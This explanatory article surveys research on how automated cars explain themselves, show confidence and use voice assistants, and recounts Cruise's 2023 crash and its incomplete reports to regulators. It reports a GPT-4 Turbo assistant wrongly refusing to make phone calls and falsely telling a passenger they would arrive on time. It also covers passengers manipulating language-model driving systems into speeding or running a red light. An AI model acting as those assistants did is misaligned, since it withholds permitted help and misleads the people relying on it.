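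The study's design limits what the ratings can show. Participants saw each scene three times, so they might hear about a pedestrian in one video and a cyclist in the next, which made errors easier to spot than they would be on a single trip. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

### Vague explanations that hide errors

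A designer can avoid visible errors by improving the car's perception or by making its explanations less specific. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested the second option at the University of Oxford. Their 39 participants each took three rides of about four minutes in a driving simulator, wearing a virtual-reality headset. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

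On one ride the voice was vague. It called pedestrians "road users", all moving vehicles "vehicle", and traffic lights "traffic sign" without giving their colour. The explanations on the other two rides were specific, so they exposed any perception error. On one of these rides, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong because the voice called a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. In one, the voice said the car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

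After each ride, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average response | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

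People were significantly more anxious on the ride where half the specific explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. Perceived safety differed significantly only between the two rides with specific explanations, although Omeiza and colleagues had expected vague explanations to make people feel safer. The wish to take over was significantly stronger on the ride with many errors than on the vague ride, but it did not differ significantly between the two specific rides.

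So vague explanations had no benefit for the designer when the car's perception was good. Several participants found them hard to understand or badly timed, and one wanted to hear whether the light was red or green. But when perception was poor, specific explanations made passengers anxious, and vague ones could have hidden the car's poor perception from them. One participant said of the ride with vague explanations that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings".

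Suppose a passenger thinks a car is equally likely to misidentify 5% or 50% of the things it describes. One specific explanation that turns out to be wrong raises the probability that the car has the 50% error rate from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. A vague explanation would sound the same at either error rate, so the passenger stays calm but the probability remains 50%.

This gives a designer who wants calm passengers a reason to make explanations vaguer as the car's perception gets worse, which is when specific ones would be most informative. Developers often treat higher trust as success. For example, *What's Happening* (2025) describes a language model that explains a car's actions to passengers, and reports as a main result that it raised trust by over 30% in ordinary environments. That figure does not show whether the extra trust was justified.

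Vague explanations are arguably reasonable in a driverless taxi, because passengers cannot take over and mistaking a van for a bus may not affect the driving. Omeiza and colleagues suggest adapting the amount of detail to the recipient, since engineers and remote operators can use information that would only worry a passenger. This seems sensible as long as someone acts on the detailed version. In a Level 2 car, hiding the errors from the driver would be dangerous.

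### Displaying a confidence percentage

A car could also show how sure it is. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with pedestrians in *Uncertainty on Display*. In virtual reality, 26 people had to cross a street at night, with no traffic lights or marked crossing, as a driverless car approached. A screen on the front of the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In two other conditions, the car showed its confidence by slowing, speeding up and slowing again, with larger changes of speed when confidence was low.

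The car stopped every time and projected a green crossing onto the road, but participants trusted it more and felt safer when it signalled high confidence. This result pools the two ways the car signalled confidence, percentages and movements, and the researchers found no sign that the effect on trust or on how safe people felt differed between them. Participants also trusted the car more when it displayed a number than when it hesitated. That comparison is less clear because the car with the number also braked smoothly, and people may have responded to the braking.

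The researchers chose the percentages to represent high and low confidence rather than taking them from a working detector, and the car behaved equally safely with both. The experiment therefore shows that expressed confidence can raise trust without any improvement in performance. A maker whose cars always displayed 90% would gain trust this way even if the number was inaccurate.

An accurate confidence display would have to match the car's record, so the car should be right about nine times in ten when it displays 90%. That is a poor rate for road safety. If the number referred to the decision to yield, a person who crossed in front of two cars displaying 90% every day would face a wrong decision about once every five days. One participant said that even 95% felt insecure, but another said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%.

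People also disagreed about what the number meant. Seven thought it was the car's confidence, six thought it was the car's accuracy in detecting them, and four thought it was the battery level. In interviews, 12 participants said they would trust the car more if it communicated uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less.

### Uncertainty displays for drivers

For drivers who may have to take over, whether they do so safely is a better test than reported trust. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Automation transparency*, measured this in a simulator. Their display used an animated heartbeat to show how uncertain the automation was as conditions changed. It helped drivers calibrate their trust better and take over more safely, but it also increased their workload.

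A later study by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, looked at displays that gave a separate uncertainty for each function. This is closer to what a supervisor needs, since a car can be good at holding its lane and bad at detecting stopped vehicles. The displays helped less experienced drivers most with takeovers, but the added workload limited the benefit.

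An earlier simulator experiment used seven bars on the instrument cluster to show how well the automation was working. Drivers with the bars took over faster than those without them and spent longer on other tasks. The extra time on other tasks may reflect good calibration, because a driver who knows when the system is working poorly can look away at other times. But the driver then depends on the display being accurate. If the software reports high confidence when it is wrong, as BlueCruise's driver monitor seems to have done before the Philadelphia crash, the bars stay high and the driver keeps looking away.

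In an experiment on automated advice outside driving, telling people how confident the system was had no overall effect on how good their decisions were. They relied less on low-confidence advice, so they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and they took longer to decide.

### Before or after the manoeuvre

Even a correct explanation may do little for trust if it comes late. In *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people rode in a simulated Level 4 car through unexpected events, such as a police vehicle approaching from behind. Each person took four drives, in which the car either explained its action 7 seconds in advance, explained it within a second after acting, gave no explanation, or explained its plan and asked for permission.

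Trust ratings were highest when the car explained its action beforehand. Averaged together, the two drives with explanations before or after the action scored no better than the drive without any. Timing had no significant effect on anxiety or mental workload. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings, and participants considered the car that asked less intelligent than the one that explained itself before acting. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the car that asked permission about as high as the one that explained in advance.

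The events also differed between drives. The car that gave explanations in advance met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the one that gave them afterwards met a stopped police car, a truck that stopped abruptly and a road hazard. The researchers matched the types of event, but some of the difference in trust may still have come from the events.

An explanation given 7 seconds ahead is a forecast, and it may turn out to be wrong because a real car keeps replanning. This experiment could not reveal that drawback because all of its explanations were correct. If the car does something other than what it announced, the passenger has heard a wrong statement of the action, the kind of error that was associated with the lowest ratings in the 232-person experiment. Waiting makes the explanation more likely to be true but less useful. A car cannot give 7 seconds'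 notice in an emergency as sudden as the one at Tempe.

### How trust recovers after a malfunction

The experiments described so far mostly compared separate rides. Two simulator experiments in Germany measured drivers' trust repeatedly during one motorway drive, on a scale from 1 to 7. For some drivers, the automation malfunctioned partway through. It gave a warning, slowed the car and stopped it at the side of the road. These drivers then drove manually for a while before switching the automation back on.

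In the first experiment, with 31 people, average trust in the group with the malfunction fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next automated overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, this group's trust did not differ significantly from that of drivers who had experienced no malfunction. A request to take over also caused a temporary fall in trust. After a second request, late in the experiment, trust fell again and had not recovered by the last measurement.

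The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether a warning in advance would help preserve trust. The researchers told some drivers that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and let them experience a malfunction and the safe stop during practice. When the car later malfunctioned, this group's average trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67. Among drivers who had only been told that the car would stop safely if something went wrong, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then recovered to 5.55. The advance information did not significantly reduce trust at the start of the drive, which is encouraging for makers who worry that admitting limits will put customers off.

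Explaining why the malfunction happened may have mattered more than letting people experience one in training. In the first experiment, everyone had experienced a harmless malfunction during training without being told why it happened, and trust still fell when another occurred. But this compares two separate experiments, and the two groups that experienced the malfunction in the second had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers also tested the fall in trust within each group, which is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between the groups.

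A quick recovery of trust is good for a carmaker, but it does not mean that people's trust was accurate. A few minutes after learning that the automation could fail, the drivers trusted it about as much as before. That may be reasonable after a failure that the car detected and handled safely, but it would be less reasonable after one that the driver had to catch. These experiments included no failures that the driver had to catch.

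### Errors that nobody notices

The passengers in these experiments could lose trust because they could see that the explanations were wrong, but many errors would not be visible. Suppose a car brakes because its software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and the explanation cites a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The passenger sees the pedestrian, concludes that the car is careful and trusts it more, even though it braked because of a perception error. Such cases are plausible because the audits of driving models found fluent reasons that had little to do with the planned path.

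None of the car experiments above measured how this affects passengers. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which ordinary people could recognise mistakes. They cite research outside driving, by Cabitza and others, in which non-experts usually failed to notice wrong explanations and believed the system. The vague ride in Oxford comes closest among the driving studies because it concealed any errors, but the researchers did not test whether participants overestimated the car's perception as a result.

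The AAA Foundation's "AutonoDrive" experiment is still the best evidence that misleading words can lead drivers to trust a car too much, but its upbeat introduction came before the drive and was misleading only in its emphasis. To test false explanations directly, researchers could give two groups of drivers plausible explanations, true for one group and false for the other, and then stage a hazard that the car misses. If the drivers given false explanations looked up or braked later than the others, the explanations would have done measurable harm.

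The car's maker is also less likely to find such errors. Passengers complain and give lower ratings when a car calls a pedestrian a cyclist, but not when they believe a false reason it gives. A car could therefore get excellent ratings for its explanations even if many were untrue. To find these errors, the maker has to compare the explanations with the car's internal data.

### From simulator ratings to reliance on a road

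Ratings in these experiments predict behaviour rather poorly, even when the behaviour is hypothetical. In the 232-person study, initial trust correlated at 0.30 with the choice to rely on the car, accounting for about 9% of its variation. In the Oxford study, anxiety correlated at 0.31 with button presses and was not significantly related to where people looked. Participants in the Oxford study and in Du and colleagues' study could not take over from the car.

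Trust seems to affect monitoring. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more monitored it less. The risk of injury might make people more cautious on a real road than in a simulator. Familiarity could make them less cautious, as it did for some of the Volvo and Tesla drivers, whose behaviour changed over weeks. Most of the explanation experiments lasted about an hour or less, which is too short for such habits to form.

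The ratings are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Accurate explanations will probably lead to more trust than visibly wrong ones on real roads too, but we can't use the fall in confidence ratings from 5.16 to 3.68 to predict how often people would take over from the car.

The consequences of losing trust also depend on the person's role in the car. A robotaxi passenger who hears a wrong explanation may have an unpleasant ride and choose another service next time, but the safety of the trip is unaffected. Kaufman and colleagues warn that a person in a Level 3 car who loses trust might take control at a bad moment. For a Level 2 driver, a noticeably wrong explanation could be a useful reminder to watch the road.

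## Cabin assistants that speak for a car they do not drive

Carmakers now install voice assistants built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A passenger can ask the assistant why the car braked, but the answer may come from a program that had no part in braking. How much an assistant can truthfully say about the driving depends on its access to the driving system's data. Some assistants can also change what the car does.

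### What the assistants can see and change

Tesla has gradually given its assistant, Grok, control over more of the car's functions. When Grok launched in 2025, Tesla wrote in its release notes that Grok "does not issue commands to your car", according to eWeek's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Chatbot in Cars*. Tesla later let it add stops and change the navigation route. The summer 2026 update also let it make phone calls, change the radio station, adjust the cabin temperature and open the glovebox, according to TechRadar's *Ny Tesla-opdatering gør endelig Grok til den hjælpsomme assistent* (2026).

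Grok can also explain dashboard alerts and give driving tips, according to WhichCar. None of these functions requires access to FSD's planned path or its reasons for a manoeuvre. But if FSD is following the navigation route, a driver who changes that route by voice also changes where the car goes.

In June 2026 Elon Musk said that Tesla drivers would be able to direct the car by voice in about three months, according to techAU's *Direct your Tesla using your voice like your personal driver* (2026). The next month an owner asked to be able to tell FSD which driveway to enter, and Tesla's head of AI software replied that the company was working on it. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) adds that there was no official release date, and that owners could sometimes make FSD take a different turning by switching on the indicator early.

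Other makers give their assistants a face. NIO has NOMI, Mercedes-Benz has the MBUX Virtual Assistant and MINI has a cartoon dog called Spike. Hardin (2026) writes in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* that these characters mostly handle infotainment, such as the functions on the centre screen, and expects makers to extend them to driving.

### Hardin's argument

Hardin, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that an assistant misleads people if it speaks as the car while a separate system does the driving. The paper distinguishes three degrees of integration, which would produce different answers to the passenger who asks about the braking:

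- An observer has no access to the driving system. It can see that the car slowed and perhaps that a cyclist was near, and it guesses at the connection, much as another passenger would.
- An assistant with access to the system's own explanations can use some of its internal data, such as a map of the image areas that most influenced a neural network.
- An assistant inside the driving model could report on a decision that it helped to make.

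The observer causes the most obvious problem because people will give its guess more weight than a fellow passenger's. If the driver of a Level 2 car asks whether the car has seen the stopped truck ahead, an assistant with its own camera feed could correctly answer that there is a truck, even if the driving software has failed to detect it. The driver might then wrongly believe that the car has seen the truck, and not brake.

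Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) describe a milder version of the problem in *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to talk to passengers in a simulated car as if it were the driver. The model twice refused to phone a shop because calling while driving would be unsafe, although it was not driving. Once, after a long discussion, it told a passenger that they would arrive on time, although according to its instructions they would be two minutes late.

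Hardin also warns of psychological harm, ranging from a feeling of betrayal to psychosis at worst. This argument is speculative, since Hardin reports no experiment and acknowledges that nobody has studied how people react when they learn that the assistant and the driving system are separate. Hardin proposes telling some participants about the separation during a drive and measuring their trust before and after. The study would be more useful for safety if it also recorded how closely participants watched the road.

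Connecting the assistant more closely to the driving system does not guarantee honest answers either. A map of influential image areas shows which parts of the scene affected the network's output, but not what the network inferred from them. Even text that a driving model itself generates may have little effect on the car's path, as the audits of such models found. A simpler remedy is for the assistant to make clear that it does not drive the car, for example by answering, "I can't see why the car braked, but there is a cyclist on the right."

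### Separate voices and friendly voices

Another possible remedy is to give each system its own voice, so that people judge each function separately. In a 2023 experiment, Wintersberger had people supervise a Level 2 car while reading and talking to several assistants, each representing a different subsystem. Trust ratings, monitoring and driving behaviour gave no evidence that the separate voices improved trust calibration. Participants already distinguished between the subsystems and based their overall trust mainly on how they perceived the driving automation.

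This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests a good music recommendation won't necessarily make people trust the steering. But people in an experiment about supervising a car may think harder about its parts than owners do. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that confidence earned through useful advice might carry over to the driving. A test would have to vary the quality of the advice and of the driving independently.

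A conversational assistant can make people feel closer to it. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), 40 people drove a motion simulator three times: without an assistant, with one that spoke only scripted lines, and with one based on ChatGPT that could hold a conversation. Each drive included hazards, such as a dog running into the road or a car cutting in. After each hazard, a human operator played the same sympathetic remarks with both assistants, so the main difference between them was the free conversation.

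| Average result | No assistant | Scripted | ChatGPT-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust in the assistant | – | 2.63 | 3.77 |
| Cognitive trust in the assistant | – | 4.64 | 4.82 |
| Perceived competence | – | 4.29 | 5.03 |
| Lane deviation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The differences in emotional trust and competence were statistically significant, but the difference in cognitive trust was not. So people felt more attached to the conversational assistant but did not clearly judge it more dependable. They also drove more steadily with it, which surprised the researchers, who had expected conversation to distract drivers.

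Participants drove manually throughout, at Level 0, so the study cannot show whether emotional trust in an assistant makes people rely too much on automation. However, they did ask the assistant nineteen questions seeking driving guidance, such as whether to overtake the car ahead or go around people in the road. The assistant was a ChatGPT app on a tablet behind the driver's seat, where it was poorly placed to judge gaps in traffic.

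There is less evidence that human-like assistants cause overreliance. Hardin cites a 2025 review by Ban and Jeon for the claim that they do. In other studies Hardin cites, a more human-like appearance raised trust, but higher trust ratings alone do not establish overreliance.

Trusting an assistant can also make a driver rely less on the automation if the assistant issues the takeover requests. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) put a small humanoid robot in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation. Everything the robot told 15 people was accurate, but only two-thirds of what it told another 15 was. The first group took over faster. They also obeyed more of the takeover requests, but only when the robot gave a short message and waited for questions. Everyone experienced that version second, so practice may have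 contributed. Because both groups had a robot, the study does not show whether a human-like body helps or harms.

### Keeping a passive driver alert

The best safety argument for assistants is that they can counter boredom. A half-asleep Level 3 driver will struggle to respond to a takeover request.

Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact*, tested this with 40 people in a real Level 3 prototype on a closed track in Australia. Participants watched videos for about half an hour while the car drove, then sat through repeated three-minute laps with nothing to do. Near the end, an assistant called Zoe talked with 25 of them for two minutes. It asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 had no conversation. Everyone rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9:

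| Average sleepiness | Start | Before the conversation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Zoe | 3.16 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Without Zoe | 3.13 | 4.07 | 4.67 |

The change in ratings over the drive differed significantly between the two groups. However, the last rating came soon after the conversation, so the effect may not have lasted. The comparison group had no stimulation, and music or a chime might also have made people feel more awake. The researchers ended each drive with a takeover request but did not analyse how well people responded, so the study shows that people felt more awake after the conversation but not whether they drove better.

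Cockram and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Mahajan and others, drivers who heard recorded messages from an assistant every three minutes were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully.

Zoe did not need to know the car's plans or speak as the driver to be useful, so its benefit is compatible with Hardin's objection. A voice can still confuse people about its purpose. One participant reached for the steering wheel when Zoe first spoke, then relaxed on realising that it was not a request to take over. Feng points to a more dangerous confusion, in which a phrase such as "you can continue reading" gives a driver permission to do so. An assistant in a Level 2 car should never give that permission.

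Designers can also limit interruptions. In *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 passengers in virtual reality found an assistant less disruptive when it delayed or omitted unimportant messages. Trust did not differ between this assistant and one that announced every event immediately.

### A passenger in a hurry

Once an assistant can influence the driving, a careless or dishonest request becomes a safety problem. Hardin contrasts a passenger who says where to stop outside a building with one who complains that the car is too careful. An assistant might take the complaint as a reason to cut off other traffic.

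Researchers at Purdue University tested a car that responded to "I'm in a hurry" on a real vehicle by 2024, as described in Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows*. A later simulation from the same university shows in detail how a system can handle such a request. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, used Jev, a language model that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of writing text. When a passenger says, "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly," the system works as follows:

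1. Jev estimates the probability that the passenger is explicitly asking the car to hit something, harm someone or break a traffic law. At 0.8 or more the system refuses. Between 0.2 and 0.8 it holds the request for clarification.
2. It ignores the request if the probability that it has nothing to do with driving is at least 0.5.
3. Otherwise, Jev scores how aggressively the passenger wants the car to drive, from 0 (stop) to 4 (as fast as possible), and identifies any manoeuvre they want. The system adds a standard phrase, such as "assertive: drive somewhat faster than traffic".
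4. Every half second, a second model predicts how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds if the car sped up, slowed down, changed lane or carried on.
5. Ordinary code checks each prediction for collisions and calculates the time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which it is closing. It labels anything under 1.5 seconds as dangerous.
6. Jev picks the safe option that best suits the passenger.

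For example, a car that is 12 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, so speeding up would count as dangerous. In one of the researchers' scenes, a car with a hurried passenger was on a motorway slip road. Changing lane would have caused a collision, and accelerating would have left 0.8 seconds to the end of the slip road, so the car kept its speed.

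Across 500 simulated runs with various requests, or none, the same decision model collided in 26.0% of runs without the predictions and 2.4% with them. In traffic replayed from recordings of two Californian freeways, the rate fell from 48.2% to 2.8%. Most of the improvement came from having any prediction at all, since assuming that other vehicles would keep their speed and direction reduced the rate in the simulated runs to 2.8%.

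A collision rate of 2.4% is far too high for a real road, because each run lasted at most ten seconds. The scenes were deliberately difficult merges, so the figure does not predict ordinary driving, but the method still needs another safeguard. The system tells Jev to avoid dangerous options but does not block them. When a safe option existed, Jev followed that instruction in 98.7% of decisions and broke it in about one in 77. Code that removed dangerous options before Jev chose would prevent those errors, but not errors in the predictions.

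The checks also focus on collisions. Jev rejects an explicit request to break the law, but the consequences it later compares do not include whether the car would exceed the speed limit. A request to hurry could therefore lead to speeding the passenger never asked for, unless another part of the car enforces the limit.

### Which requests to accept, bound or refuse

A planner with firm limits could sort a hurried passenger's requests like this:

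| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| "Take the quickest route." | Accept. The route changes but the driving rules do not. |
| "Move into the left lane." | Accept, but wait for a safe gap. |
| "I'm late, please hurry." | Bound. Accelerate more briskly or overtake sooner, within the speed limit and minimum gaps. |
| "Go just 5 km/h over the limit." | Refuse, and explain why. |
| "That light is green, go." | Check the light again. Do not treat the statement as proof. |
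| "Stop the car." | Accept, but choose a safe way and place to stop. |

A car can sometimes make a passenger's request safe just by waiting. In one of Qu and colleagues' replayed scenes, a passenger asked to move left as another car approached in that lane at 18 metres per second. Without predictions, the car moved at once and crashed 0.95 seconds later, but with predictions it waited 1.5 seconds before changing lane.

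Requests are easier to handle than statements about the road. *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction* (Seegert, Moller and Betz, 2026) connects a language model to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The model translates speech into a command from a fixed list, and a separate validation layer rejects commands that are off the list or have out-of-bounds values. The model tells the passenger the outcome only after Autoware has reported whether the command worked, so it cannot announce a turn that the car has rejected. This is a practical way to keep an assistant's statements about actions accurate, but it does not explain why the car acts as it does.

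But the list includes corrections to the car's perception. In the simulation, a passenger said, "The traffic light is green, you can go," and the car overrode a red light. Seegert and colleagues intended this for when the car misreads a light. The validation layer can check whether the command is permitted, but not whether the passenger is right.

Passengers will sometimes lie to get a car to go faster. Stampf and colleagues put 14 people in a virtual car that obeyed the speed limit while they tried to reach a bakery before it closed. Five bargained for a few more kilometres per hour or argued that the road was empty. Others tried to get around the limit by claiming that there was an emergency or that a sign showed a higher limit. Such appeals might get a human driver to speed up, and they might also work on a language model that can change the speed.

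*Vision and Language* (2026) warns that speech recognition errors could change a car's path without the passenger knowing, and suggests treating instructions as preferences that must still satisfy traffic rules as the scene changes. Text in the scene, such as writing on a sign, can also influence models that interpret language. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an assistant that restates every request as driving faster, driving more carefully or stopping, and asks the passenger to confirm it. That would catch a misheard word, but a passenger who wants the car to speed will confirm the request. The exchange also takes time. Seegert and colleagues' model needed about 1.7 seconds to translate a command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres, so an emergency stop needs a button as well.

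Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, measured how well language models choose how to respond to a command. Their 202 scenarios specified who was speaking, what the car was doing and which functions were available. A model could carry out the command, refuse, ask for clarification or confirmation, leave the action to the driver, treat the command as an emergency, or identify the function as unavailable. For instance, if asked to switch off lane assistance at highway speed, the model should leave that to the driver.

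The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose correctly in 180 scenarios (89.1%). It carried out 3 of the 161 commands that it should not have carried out, and the other two commercial models carried out 2 each. A much smaller model made no such errors when the researchers gave it only general safety advice, but it also refused all 41 legitimate commands. The researchers assumed that the car had transcribed every word and identified every speaker correctly, so errors could be more common in a real cabin. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software must check permissions and the state of the car before a command is carried out. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that check would still be worthwhile because it does not depend on how persuasive the passenger is.

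The way a car refuses a request also affects how frustrated people get. In the bakery experiment, people rated their frustration at 16.4 on a scale from 1 to 21 when the car ignored them, and at 10.0 when the assistant asked about their urgency and explained the risks. The assistant could also offer something legal, such as phoning the bakery. Even so, 10 of the 14 wanted to take control after the explanation. The virtual car had no steering wheel, but a driver in a Level 2 car who gets the same answer can press the accelerator.

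## Cruise in San Francisco: a crash, an incomplete account and a lost permit

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over, so its software must control the car after a crash as well as before one. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a San Francisco subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers.

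Much of the public evidence comes from two reviews that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials. Exponent, the consultancy that also reviewed research on driver assistance, analysed the car's data. In a commentary, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The published parts still give the timing of the crash in detail.

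### The crash

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the woman; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
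| 1.17 seconds before | She separates from the Nissan |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.3 seconds before | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stops |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts to move again |
| 5.8 seconds after | It detects a wheel problem and begins an immediate stop |
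| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The software had classified and tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan indicated that the two would collide. But the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, and did not account for the possibility that a collision could throw her sideways. The car kept accelerating and reached about 19 mph.

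Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had requested braking as she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It started about half a second after she landed. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because the whole sequence lasted 2.9 seconds and Exponent assumed that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake.

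Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. By Exponent's own figures, however, braking at that moment would have left about two seconds to spare, which suggests the collision was avoidable. Comparing the software with a human driver is reasonable for deciding blame, but software does not need two seconds to react.

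### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and chose how to stop. The estimate depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, and the software worked this out from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, although she was in front of the car.

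In Tempe, Uber's software failed because it kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. Classification mattered less in the San Francisco crash, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person. The important error was about the pedestrian's location.

The side collision triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road, rather than the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the position as a place to stop, and the car drove on.

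Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Suppose dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Then the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A brief view of one leg was not enough evidence to be that confident that nobody was there.

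Once the car was moving, a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have gone much further, because Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over. According to Exponent, an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

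Remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent the dragging because the car moved again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote operator described hearing bumps and another saw the car already pulling over. But Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems. It said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

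### What Cruise told officials

A Cruise director posted at 3:45 the next morning that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed any officials. But managers concentrated on correcting early news reports that had blamed the Cruise car without mentioning the Nissan. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash at the briefings and wait for questions.

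| Audience | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 3 October | Froze or stopped early in the meeting; Cruise sent a full copy that afternoon | Nothing in the meeting or in the first two written reports |
| California DMV, 3 October | Disputed; Cruise sent a full copy on 13 October | Nothing explicit |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates robotaxis, 3 October | None; Cruise sent a full copy on 19 October | Nothing by phone; a written answer on 19 October mentioned the pullover but not the dragging |
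| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, 3 October | Full video, played several times | Confirmed it when they asked |
| Reporters, 3 October | A clip that left out the dragging | Said the car had stopped immediately after the impact |

In the meeting with city officials, the video played properly, and the dragging was visible enough that one official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise said yes. In the other meetings, Cruise's staff knew about the connection problems but did not describe what the officials might have missed.

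Before the meeting, NHTSA had asked how the car moved "following impact", so Cruise cannot fairly say that the agency failed to ask. Cruise's preparation notes describe the second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". After the meeting, one of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

Cruise and the DMV disagree about whether Cruise showed the full video in their meeting. All but one of Cruise's participants said that the company played it, or tried to. California DMV (2023) states in its suspension order that the footage ended at the first stop and that the DMV learned of the car's later movement from another agency. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer did not settle the matter. Cruise and the CPUC also disagree about whether Cruise offered during their phone call to show the video.

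Cruise's written reports to NHTSA did not depend on an internet connection, and federal rules required them to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left most of the work to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report on 3 October. In the second, a week later, Cruise reported no updates. Only the third report, on 3 November, described the car pulling the woman forward, after GM had pressed for it. Some employees said they had thought the reports needed to cover only the collision, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule's wording.

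Cruise deliberately withheld the full account from reporters. Managers discussed correcting its public account and decided not to, partly to avoid another round of news coverage. Staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately hours after senior members of the communications team learned that it had not.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which supports the finding on intent. But the firm interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. Some of them described colleagues' relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Ten months after the firm reached its conclusion, Cruise also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

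### Penalties and GM's withdrawal

Cruise paid three fines over its reporting and none for the driving error. In January 2024 it offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle, and that June the commission approved a settlement of $112,500. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September for incomplete crash reports. In November, the agreement with prosecutors added a criminal fine of $500,000 and deferred prosecution for three years.

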